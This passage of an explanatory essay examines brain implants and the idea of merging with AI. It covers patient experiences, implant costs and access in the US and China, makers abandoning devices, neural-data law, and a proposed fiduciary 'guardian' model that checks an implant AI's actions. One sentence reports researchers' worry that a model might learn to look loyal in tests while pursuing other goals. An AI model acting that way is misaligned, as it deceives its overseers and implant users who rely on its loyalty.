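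The woman known as Patient 6 had hated her epilepsy. It had brought her depression and teasing, and she thought of it as an opponent. At first the device felt "like an alien", but it became part of every day and night, and she compared it to a teddy bear that she took to bed. She slept better and felt less stressed. She could bake, bathe and shower safely, and make decisions without worrying about what might happen next. She came to speak of the device as herself ("it was me, it became me") and said she had found herself with it.

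Gilbert and colleagues interpret this as the device becoming part of her embodied identity. They are also a little wary, because she said she felt she could do anything and nothing could stop her, which they take as a possible sign of a distorted view of her own abilities. They add that an interview can show how someone experiences a device, but not whether her description of herself is accurate.

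NeuroVista ran out of money in 2013, and she had to give up the implant. In 2023, *MIT Technology Review* named her as Rita Leggett and reported that she and her husband had tried to buy the device and were willing to mortgage their house again. In a paper in *Brain Stimulation* the same year, Gilbert, Marcello Ienca and Mark Cook described the removal as the loss of a part of herself. Years later she still grieved for the device and said she had never again felt as safe or as confident.

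Her grief was real, but it is hard to tell how much of it was for a lost self. Removing the implant also took away the warnings that let her bathe without fear. Someone who lost a guide dog might grieve similarly, and we wouldn't conclude from this that the dog had been part of the owner's mind.

Other people in the trial reacted differently to the same device. Patient 3 had coped with epilepsy by pretending it did not exist, and had not thought of herself as epileptic. Her device was "always beeping and always red". It made her feel sick all the time and different from everyone else, whereas before she had felt strange only during a seizure. She said it left her no control over what she was going to do, and she became depressed again, as she had been earlier in her life. Patient 4 ignored the signals and carried on as usual. Patients 1, 2 and 5 gained confidence without describing any fusion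 with the device, and Patient 1 said he did not think it had changed him as a person.

The contrast between Patients 3 and 6 suggests that a device's effect on someone's sense of self depends heavily on the information it gives them and how they saw themselves beforehand. Gilbert and colleagues suggest that researchers might turn away volunteers whose self-image already conflicts with their illness. Six interviews are too few to show how common either reaction would be. Cook, who co-wrote the study, had also led the trial.

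### What people with recording implants say

People with recording implants have mostly told their stories to journalists or the companies that made the devices. The fullest account of Noland Arbaugh comes from Vance, a biographer of Musk who has visited Neuralink dozens of times and filmed a documentary about it. Before the surgery, Arbaugh felt he took from his family and gave nothing back. He hoped testing the implant would give him a purpose, and he loved the idea of becoming a cyborg. His main worry was how his mother would feel if something went wrong.

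He was therefore enthusiastic about merging before he received the implant, which makes it hard to attribute his later enthusiasm to it. The implant gave him independence and a role in the world. When many of its threads slipped out of his brain in 2024, he told reporters that he had cried at the thought of losing what he had just regained. Casey Harrell similarly compared losing the ability to communicate to being trapped when his speech implant first worked. In these accounts, neither man described a new way of thinking.

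Academic studies of such users are rare. In 2020 Johannes Kögel and colleagues published interviews in which users of brain-computer interfaces saw themselves as active operators of the technology. Two years later, Andrea Serino and colleagues tested this feeling of agency directly in a paralysed man. His implant read the hand movements he attempted, and electrodes on his arm made the muscles carry them out. The researchers sometimes gave him feedback that did not match his attempt, then asked whether he had produced the movement. His sense of agency depended on the match, and activity in his motor cortex reflected it. This suggests that an action through an implant can feel like one's own for much the same reason as an ordinary action, because the result fits the intention. However, the study tested only one man's hand movements, and it is easier to check whether a movement matches an intention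 than whether an opinion does.

### Telling a changed mind from a familiar tool

Feeling merged with a device doesn't reliably show that the device has changed how the mind works. Patient 6's implant sent no signals into her brain and affected her only through lights and sounds, yet she felt that it had become her. Deep brain stimulation acts directly on brain circuits, but most of the patients Merner and colleagues followed kept the traits they valued.

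It is harder to tell whether an implant can alter someone's cognitive structure, meaning which tasks memory, attention, emotion and reasoning each handle and how they depend on one another. A patient planning her bath around a seizure warning would not be an example, since people plan walks around the weather forecast in the same way. A large gain in her confidence would not be one either if it came from knowing that she was safe. Arbaugh no longer needs to think about his hand when he moves a cursor, but that would be the result of ordinary practice, as when a driver stops thinking about the pedals.

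It would be different if, after years of seizure warnings, someone could no longer judge any risk, even one unrelated to epilepsy, without looking for a signal. It would also be different if a person's emotions stopped influencing her choices as they used to, or if her memory worked only when the device was on. The loss of verbal fluency after deep brain stimulation (DBS) falls short of this, since one skill can weaken without changing how the others work together.

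To find out, researchers could follow implant patients for at least five years, testing them before surgery and every year afterwards, with the device on and off, and comparing them with similar patients still waiting for an implant. Suppose both groups can name 40 words in a fluency test at the start. After five years, the waiting group manages 38 and the implant group 35, or 37 with the stimulator off. The disease and ageing would account for two of the five lost words, and the current for another two. The last one would come from the surgery or from a lasting change in the brain. Leaving the stimulator off for the first few months in half the patients would help to show which.

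These scores would still measure only how much ability people had lost. To learn whether the mind was organised differently after surgery, the researchers could ask participants to remember a string of digits during the fluency test. A participant might produce three fewer words when remembering digits before surgery, and ten fewer afterwards. If the waiting group showed no such change, her fluency would now depend more on working memory, even if her score without the digits had stayed the same.

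Losing an ability when the device is gone would not prove much by itself, because people who rely on satellite navigation may also get worse at finding their way. Researchers would have to give participants time to practise without the implant and see whether the old ability came back. If the implant gave advice, they could also give another group equally useful warnings from a wrist-worn device. If that group felt just as merged with the wrist-worn device, something other than electrodes in the brain would be producing the feeling.

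Nobody has run such a study in healthy people, and it would be hard to justify the surgery. The closest substitutes are people such as Arbaugh, who have spinal cord injuries but no disease that is slowly changing the brain. Researchers could begin following them now. But their implants only record brain activity, so even a long study would show little about a device that took part in their thinking.

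## Who would get implants and on what terms

Critics of merging expect the benefits to go to a rich minority, while Buchanan expects useful inventions to spread as mobile phones did. The history of cochlear implants and deep brain stimulators, which have been on sale for decades, partly supports both views.

### Forty years of implants

The United States approved its first cochlear implant in 1984. An implant there usually costs between $30,000 and $100,000, including surgery and follow-up. In 2022 the hearing researcher Fan-Gang Zeng estimated that about a million people worldwide had one.

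In 2016 Donna Sorkin and Craig Buchman compared access to cochlear implants in six rich countries. About half of the American children who could benefit from an implant had one, compared with 97 per cent in Australia. Among adults, the share was below 10 per cent in all six countries. Public insurance pays for implants in most of these countries, so price can't be the main reason so few adults have them. Doctors often fail to refer older patients, many people manage with hearing aids or don't want surgery, and some deaf people don't think deafness needs fixing.

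Insurance also affects what happens after the operation. In 2010 Chang and colleagues studied 133 children at one centre in Ohio. Children on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes, were as likely as privately insured children to get a first implant, and got it at about the same age. But their odds of getting a second one were less than half as high. They also had more complications and missed 35 per cent of follow-up appointments, compared with 23 per cent for privately insured children. So paying for everyone's device would not give everyone the same benefit.

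Access to brain implants differs greatly by race, even among insured people. In 2014 Allison Willis and colleagues studied Parkinson's patients on Medicare, the American public insurance for people over 65 and some younger disabled people. A Black patient's odds of having a deep brain stimulator were about a fifth of a white patient's, and patients from richer neighbourhoods had higher odds. Patients usually need a neurologist's referral before a surgeon will consider the operation, so part of the gap may arise before anyone discusses payment.

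Staff shortages limit access in poorer countries as much as price does, because a donated device is of little use where nobody can fit or tune it. Specialists estimated in 2020 that neurosurgeons had implanted about 208,000 deep brain stimulators worldwide. Michael Dewan and colleagues calculated in 2018 that low- and middle-income countries needed another 23,300 neurosurgeons just to treat essential cases such as head injuries. Audiologists adjust cochlear implants, and according to the World Health Organization, 93 per cent of low-income countries have fewer than one audiologist per million people.

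### Why an implant is unlike a phone

The first handheld mobile phone went on sale in the United States for $3,995, at about the same time as the first approved cochlear implant. By 2023, 78 per cent of people worldwide aged ten or over owned a mobile phone, according to the International Telecommunication Union. Most people have no use for a cochlear implant, but even in rich countries, fewer than one in ten of the adults who could benefit from one has one.

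In IEEE Spectrum's *Q&A*, published when Neuralink was new, Anders Sandberg said he was not too worried that only the wealthy would get brain enhancements. He expected the price of a device to fall quickly, as it does for most electronics. He was more concerned about enhancements that need a lot of service, because the price of a service depends on salaries.

A brain implant is partly a device and partly a service. Suppose, using invented figures, that the hardware costs $60,000 and the surgery and follow-up cost another $40,000. If the price of the hardware halves every two years, it will fall by 97 per cent in ten years, to $1,875. The patient's total bill will fall only from $100,000 to $41,875, because surgeons, nurses and technicians still have to be paid.

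Maintenance adds to the cost of an implant. A deep brain stimulator with an ordinary battery needs another operation every three to five years to replace the power unit. Sandberg pointed out that upgrading an implant requires surgery in hospital to remove hardware from the head, not just a trip to a shop as with a phone. Phones also reached poor countries because people could share them and buy them second-hand, which nobody can do with electrodes in the cortex.

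In the earlier example of two groups who get implants at different times, these differences favour Group A, because Group B would have to wait for hospitals and staff as well as lower prices.

### What a BCI costs and who pays

Most people with a BCI got it in a trial and paid nothing, so there is little evidence of a market price. The best estimates come from Neuralink's plans. Bloomberg reported in 2023 that the company expected each operation to cost it about $10,500, including parts and labour, and planned to charge insurers about $40,000. In 2025 Bloomberg described a newer plan for 20,000 operations a year by 2031, at $50,000 or more each, which would bring in at least $1 billion a year.

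An operation must cost more than $10,500 once research is included. Fierce Biotech's *Neuralink to kick-start 'high-volume production'* reports that Neuralink raised $650 million in one funding round in 2025. That is $650,000 per patient if spread over 1,000 patients, but $32,500 if spread over 20,000. High volume would therefore lower the price a company needs to charge, even if the operation became no cheaper.

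On 31 December 2025 Musk wrote that Neuralink would begin high-volume production and almost entirely automated surgery in 2026. The implant's threads would go through the dura, the tough outer membrane of the brain, so surgeons would no longer remove a piece of it. In The Debrief's *Neuralink Reaches 21 Patients*, Carolina Aguilar, who runs the rival company INBRAIN Neuroelectronics, said that "high-volume" realistically meant hundreds of implants a year, moving towards the low thousands. She thought tens of thousands were possible eventually. Neuralink has had about 30 recipients to date, so even hundreds a year would be a large increase.

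Automation could save surgeons' time and let less specialised hospitals offer the operation. But patients would still need brain scans, someone to monitor the anaesthetic, and a hospital that could treat a bleed. The price may fall only slowly, as it has for laser eye surgery. A machine does the most delicate part of that operation in seconds, yet the surgery has cost around $2,000 an eye in the United States for about two decades. Inflation has made that cheaper in real terms, but the price hasn't fallen nearly as much as the price of computing.

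The number of operations would also limit access. At 20,000 a year, it would take about 4,100 years to give implants to 1 per cent of the world's people. A hundredfold increase would cut this to 41 years, but many of the first devices would need replacing before the last recipients got theirs. If merging with AI required surgery, most people alive today would not be able to do it.

In the United States, the main question for patients is whether insurers will pay. *China's First Commercial Brain Implant Shows Why Neurotechnology Needs Governance* (Dhawan, 2026) describes RAPID, a new scheme that aims to coordinate the FDA's approval of certain devices with Medicare's decision on whether to cover them. It applies to "breakthrough" devices for life-threatening or irreversibly debilitating conditions. A patient with ALS might therefore get an implant soon after approval at little cost, and the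 first users would be disabled people, as they are now. A healthy person who wanted the same device to keep up with AI would have to pay the whole bill, so the first people to get implants for enhancement would probably be rich.

### China's fees and who pays them

China set up fees for BCI surgery before it had a product on the market. Zhao (2025) reported that in March 2025 the National Healthcare Security Administration created fee categories for implanting and removing an invasive BCI, and for fitting a non-invasive one. Hubei province then capped the fees at 6,552 yuan (about $900) for implantation, 3,139 yuan for removal and 966 yuan for non-invasive fitting, according to CGTN (2025). *중 'BCI·수술 로봇·인공심장' 등 첨단 의료기술 의료보험체계 편입*, from the South Korean news agency Newspim, gives implant fees of 6,000 to 7,000 yuan for Beijing, Hubei and Zhejiang.

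These fees don't include the device, however, so a BCI costs more than $900. In August 2025 Shanghai's medical insurance bureau said that its implantation fee covered staff and basic supplies, and that hospitals would bill other materials separately at cost. The bureau let each hospital set its own fee and kept the procedure outside basic public insurance for the time being. The first patient billed under the national system had his operation in Wuhan that November. Sixth Tone's *China Performs First Brain Implant Procedure Under State Pricing* (2025) reports that research funds covered his 6,552 yuan fee.

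Within 48 hours of the NEO implant's approval in March 2026, the national insurance agency gave it a billing code. Hospitals had usually waited one or two years before they could charge for a new technology, according to Newspim. The code lets hospitals charge for the implant but does not determine who pays. Conventus Law's *China Clears World's First Invasive Brain-Computer Interface For Commercial Use* presents the code as the last step to reimbursement, but eleven days after the approval, the Shanghai bureau added BCI implant materials to its insurance list and marked them "not paid".

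Shanghai's Huashan Hospital carried out the first commercial NEO operation on 13 July 2026. Jin (2026), in *Shanghai Hospital Performs World's First Commercial BCI Implant Surgery Using Homegrown Device*, reports that a supplementary policy backed by the city will pay 30 per cent of the cost of eligible materials, up to 150,000 yuan a year. If the materials cost 300,000 yuan, the policy would pay 90,000 and the patient 210,000. The patient's share would be more than twice the average annual disposable income in Shanghai, one of China's richest cities.

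Private insurers have cautiously begun to cover accidents in BCI surgery. Yicai Global's *China's Invasive BCI Surgery Receives Insurance Coverage for First Time* (2026) describes the first such policy, which covers one hospital in Zhejiang. Deng Yong, the health-law professor who wrote the article, says insurers cannot offer a standard product until they have enough data on claims and long-term follow-up to price the risk.

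Hospitals are expanding brain-computer interface (BCI) services faster than insurers are expanding coverage. Caixin's *Chinese hospitals rush to launch brain computer interface wards* (2026) reports that more than 30 hospitals had BCI wards by April 2026. Most are leading public hospitals, so patients far from a large city would have to travel. Beijing Tiantan Hospital's BCI clinic had assessed over 1,600 people by the end of 2025, according to Huanqiu. The hospital's ward manages trials of the Neucyber-1 implant, but Caixin reports that only ten people had received it.

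The price in China might eventually fall as it did for cochlear implants. In late 2024 the national insurance agency negotiated bulk purchases that cut the price of a cochlear implant set from more than 200,000 yuan to about 50,000. But several established makers were competing for that contract, whereas NEO reached the market alone. China Economic Net's *China's BCI Tech Steps Out of the Lab* (2026) still lists cost and long-term funding among the industry's unsolved problems. So far China has done more to remove the paperwork that delays new devices than to reduce what patients pay.

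### When the company stops supporting the device

People who can afford an implant may still lose the use of it. The American company Second Sight sold a retinal implant called the Argus II for about $150,000, not including surgery. A camera mounted on glasses sent images to a processing unit worn on the body, which controlled 60 electrodes in the eye. More than 350 blind people received one. They saw flashes and patches of light, which some learned to use to find doorways or follow a pavement.

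Second Sight stopped making the Argus II in 2019 to concentrate on an implant for the visual cortex, and in 2020 it ran short of money and laid off most of its staff. The journalists Eliza Strickland and Mark Harris reported in 2022 on what happened to users. A Dutch user, Jeroen Perk, broke his processing unit and could not get a replacement from the company. Ross Doerr, an American, needed a brain MRI but could not find out from Second Sight whether it was safe with his implant. Others kept using their systems, knowing that nobody would repair them.

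Other companies have also left implant users without support, as Second Sight did. Autonomic Technologies, which made a stimulator for cluster headaches, closed in 2019 after more than 700 people had received it. One of them, Markus Möllmann-Bohle, an electrical engineer, kept his working by repairing it himself. Patient 6 had to give up her implant when its maker, NeuroVista, ran out of money.

Development of an implant can continue after its maker fails. Science Corporation bought the PRIMA eye implant from Pixium Vision, an insolvent French company, and kept developing it. Cochlear, the leading maker of cochlear implants, has produced new external processors that work with implants from the 1980s. But Cochlear had a large and profitable market, which a maker of experimental brain implants may never have.

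Someone merged with an AI would depend on more things than Second Sight's users did:

| What the user needs | How it could fail | What might protect her |
|---|---|---|
| Parts, such as chargers and batteries | The maker stops producing them | Stocks of spares and published designs that others can copy |
| Software | An update changes how the device works, or updates stop | A right to keep a working version, with the code held by a third party |
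| The AI model behind the device | The supplier changes it, withdraws it or raises the price | A model that runs on the user's own hardware |
| The company | It goes bankrupt or drops the product | A fund, paid for in advance, to cover support or removal |

The third row is new. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT, then brought it back for paying users within days because so many people complained about losing a chatbot they liked. With an added layer, changing the model could alter how the user thinks, and she might no longer be able to judge whether she preferred the old version.

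Even a small yearly risk that a company will fail adds up over the decades someone might keep its implant. If the risk is 5 per cent a year (an invented figure, but not a high one for a start-up), the company's chance of surviving 20 years is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. If the user also depends on an AI supplier with the same risk, and the two fail independently, the chance that both survive is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13 per cent. If either fails, another company might take over, as happened with PRIMA.

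Existing rules help only partly. Conventus Law explains that the maker of a device in China's highest risk class must monitor harm after sale, track its devices, be able to recall them, and renew its certificate every five years. These duties protect patients while the company exists, but a bankrupt company can't carry them out unless it has set money aside or somebody else takes them on.

### Who controls the data and the settings

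Approving an implant settles little about how much power the supplier has over its user. Dhawan points out that neither the Chinese nor the American approval process determines who controls neural data after collection, how long a company may keep it, or whether the company may train AI on it.

According to Dhawan, patients typically sign one form before surgery that covers the use of their data in treatment, in research and in commercial products or AI training. She wants them to decide on each use separately and to be able to change their minds later, since an implant keeps recording for years. Withdrawing permission would be hard to put into full effect, because deleting a patient's recordings doesn't remove their influence on a decoder already trained on them. Engineers would have to retrain the decoder without those recordings. Neuralink already faces this problem because it trains its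 decoders on participants' recordings.

Consumer devices give companies at least as much freedom. In 2024 the Neurorights Foundation, which Rafael Yuste helped to set up, examined the terms of 30 companies that sell wearable neurotechnology and found that 29 appeared to have access to users' neural data with no meaningful limits.

Deep brain stimulation is a reasonable model for who should control an implant's settings. A clinician sets safe limits, and many patients can adjust the current within those limits with a hand-held controller. For an AI implant, the company should have to tell the user before it changes anything that could affect her choices, and she should be able to go back to the earlier version. An urgent security fix might have to be an exception.

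Security flaws in medical implants are a known problem. In 2017 the FDA announced a software update for about 465,000 pacemakers in the United States because an intruder might have been able to change their settings. There were no known cases of harm, but patients had to visit a clinic for the update. Since 2023, American makers of connected medical devices have had to show the FDA how they will find and fix such flaws.

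An AI implant would be harder to secure because more suppliers would be involved. Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that its chips and software might come from many companies, and that one compromised component could leak data or bias what the device does. They want each component to have access only to what it needs. The user would also need a safe way to disconnect the AI without losing basic functions. The FDA and the US cybersecurity agency already have an agreement on device security. Dhawan suggests extending it so that the health department and the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, could help set rules on neural data.

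### The law so far

In November 2025 the member states of UNESCO, the United Nations body for education, science and culture, adopted the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology*. It calls on governments to protect mental privacy and freedom of thought, and to make the technology inclusive and affordable. It also warns against using neurotechnology to monitor workers' productivity, and against using it on children without a medical reason.

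Chile has gone furthest in binding law. In 2021 it amended its constitution to require that the law protect brain activity and information drawn from it. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had promoted the change, then bought a headset from the American company Emotiv and sued over its storage of his brain recordings. In August 2023 the Supreme Court ordered Emotiv to delete the recordings and told the health and customs authorities to examine the product. Because the case concerned a headset worn for a short time, the court did not have to decide what a company owes someone with a device they cannot take off.

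In the United States, Colorado and California passed laws on neural data in 2024, and Montana and Connecticut followed in 2025. California lets people tell a company to limit its use of their neural data, while Colorado requires consent first, but only where the data is used or meant to be used to identify someone. A company that used brain signals only to guess customers' moods might not need consent in Colorado. These laws largely exclude data that existing health-privacy rules cover, which would include much of what a hospital records from a medical implant.

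The federal MIND Act, which Senators Chuck Schumer, Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey introduced in September 2025, would order the FTC to study how companies use neural data and to recommend rules. It is still a bill, and passing it would not by itself give users new rights.

| Measure | Is it binding? | Does it deal with access or privacy? |
|---|---|---|
| UNESCO's recommendation | No | Both |
| Chile's constitution and court ruling | Yes, in Chile | Privacy and mental integrity |
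| US state laws | Yes, for the companies they cover | Privacy |
| MIND Act | No, and it would mainly order a study | Mostly privacy |

Only the UNESCO text covers access in any detail, and no one can enforce it. For now, decisions about fees and insurance in Beijing, Shanghai and Washington affect who gets an implant far more than any law on neural data does. The privacy laws also do little for patients whose implants the maker no longer supports, because the right to have data deleted doesn't entitle them to spare parts.

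### A duty of loyalty

Bhattacharjee and colleagues doubt that privacy law is enough, because it controls who sees the data but not what a device does with it. Privacy law can also be too strict. A low-resolution scalp recording may reveal little more about someone than other personal data does, so treating all neural data alike could hold back useful research. They propose that AI connected to the brain should owe its user a fiduciary duty, meaning it would have to put the user's interests first, as a lawyer or trustee must do for a client.

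The duty has three parts. Loyalty would stop a company from steering users for profit and require it to tell them about conflicts of interest. Care would require thorough testing, continued monitoring and respect for the user's own decisions. Confidentiality would limit what data leaves the device. In the example of the lawyer whose machine component makes bad clauses feel suspicious, loyalty would forbid the company from exempting its business partners' clauses, even if she never found out and no data about her was shared.

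To put the duties into practice, one AI model would interpret the brain signals and propose an action, and a separate "guardian" model would check the proposal against written rules and block it if it broke them. Suppose a paralysed woman's brain begins preparing to reach for a cup before she is aware of deciding to. The system could use that early signal to make the robotic arm more responsive, but the guardian would keep the arm still until she had consciously decided to reach. The system would also need monitoring as the electrodes wore out, because the AI might fill in missing signals with guesses, to the point where the movements were no longer hers.

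Developers could train the guardian with feedback from doctors, lawyers and ethicists. Bhattacharjee and colleagues admit that a model might learn to look loyal in tests while pursuing other goals, and that a company under financial pressure could weaken the safeguards. They therefore also want outside reviewers, enforceable legal standards, changes in how companies are run, and coordination between countries.

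The hardest question is how a company could be loyal to its users when it also has shareholders. In 2019, the legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen objected to a similar proposal for social media companies, arguing that a company cannot put its users first if it makes its money from influencing them and its directors already owe duties to shareholders. The objection is weaker for an implant that users or insurers pay for, since the company then has no need to sell influence. It would apply in full to a cheap implant funded by advertising, which is one way poorer people might get one.

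A loyal device might also overrule its user for her own good. If she asked it to keep her awake for three nights to finish a contract, protecting her health would conflict with respecting her choice. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest letting users override the AI, which seems right for a decision like this one, as long as the device has not influenced her wish to stay awake.

The proposal would not help people who cannot get an implant, because a fiduciary owes loyalty only to existing clients. It would also need an addition to help people like Second Sight's users. A trustee must keep a client's money separate from his own, so that it is still there if he goes bankrupt. A law could similarly make the company put the software, spare parts and enough money for removal into a trust before the first operation. That would raise the price of every implant, so some people could not afford one.
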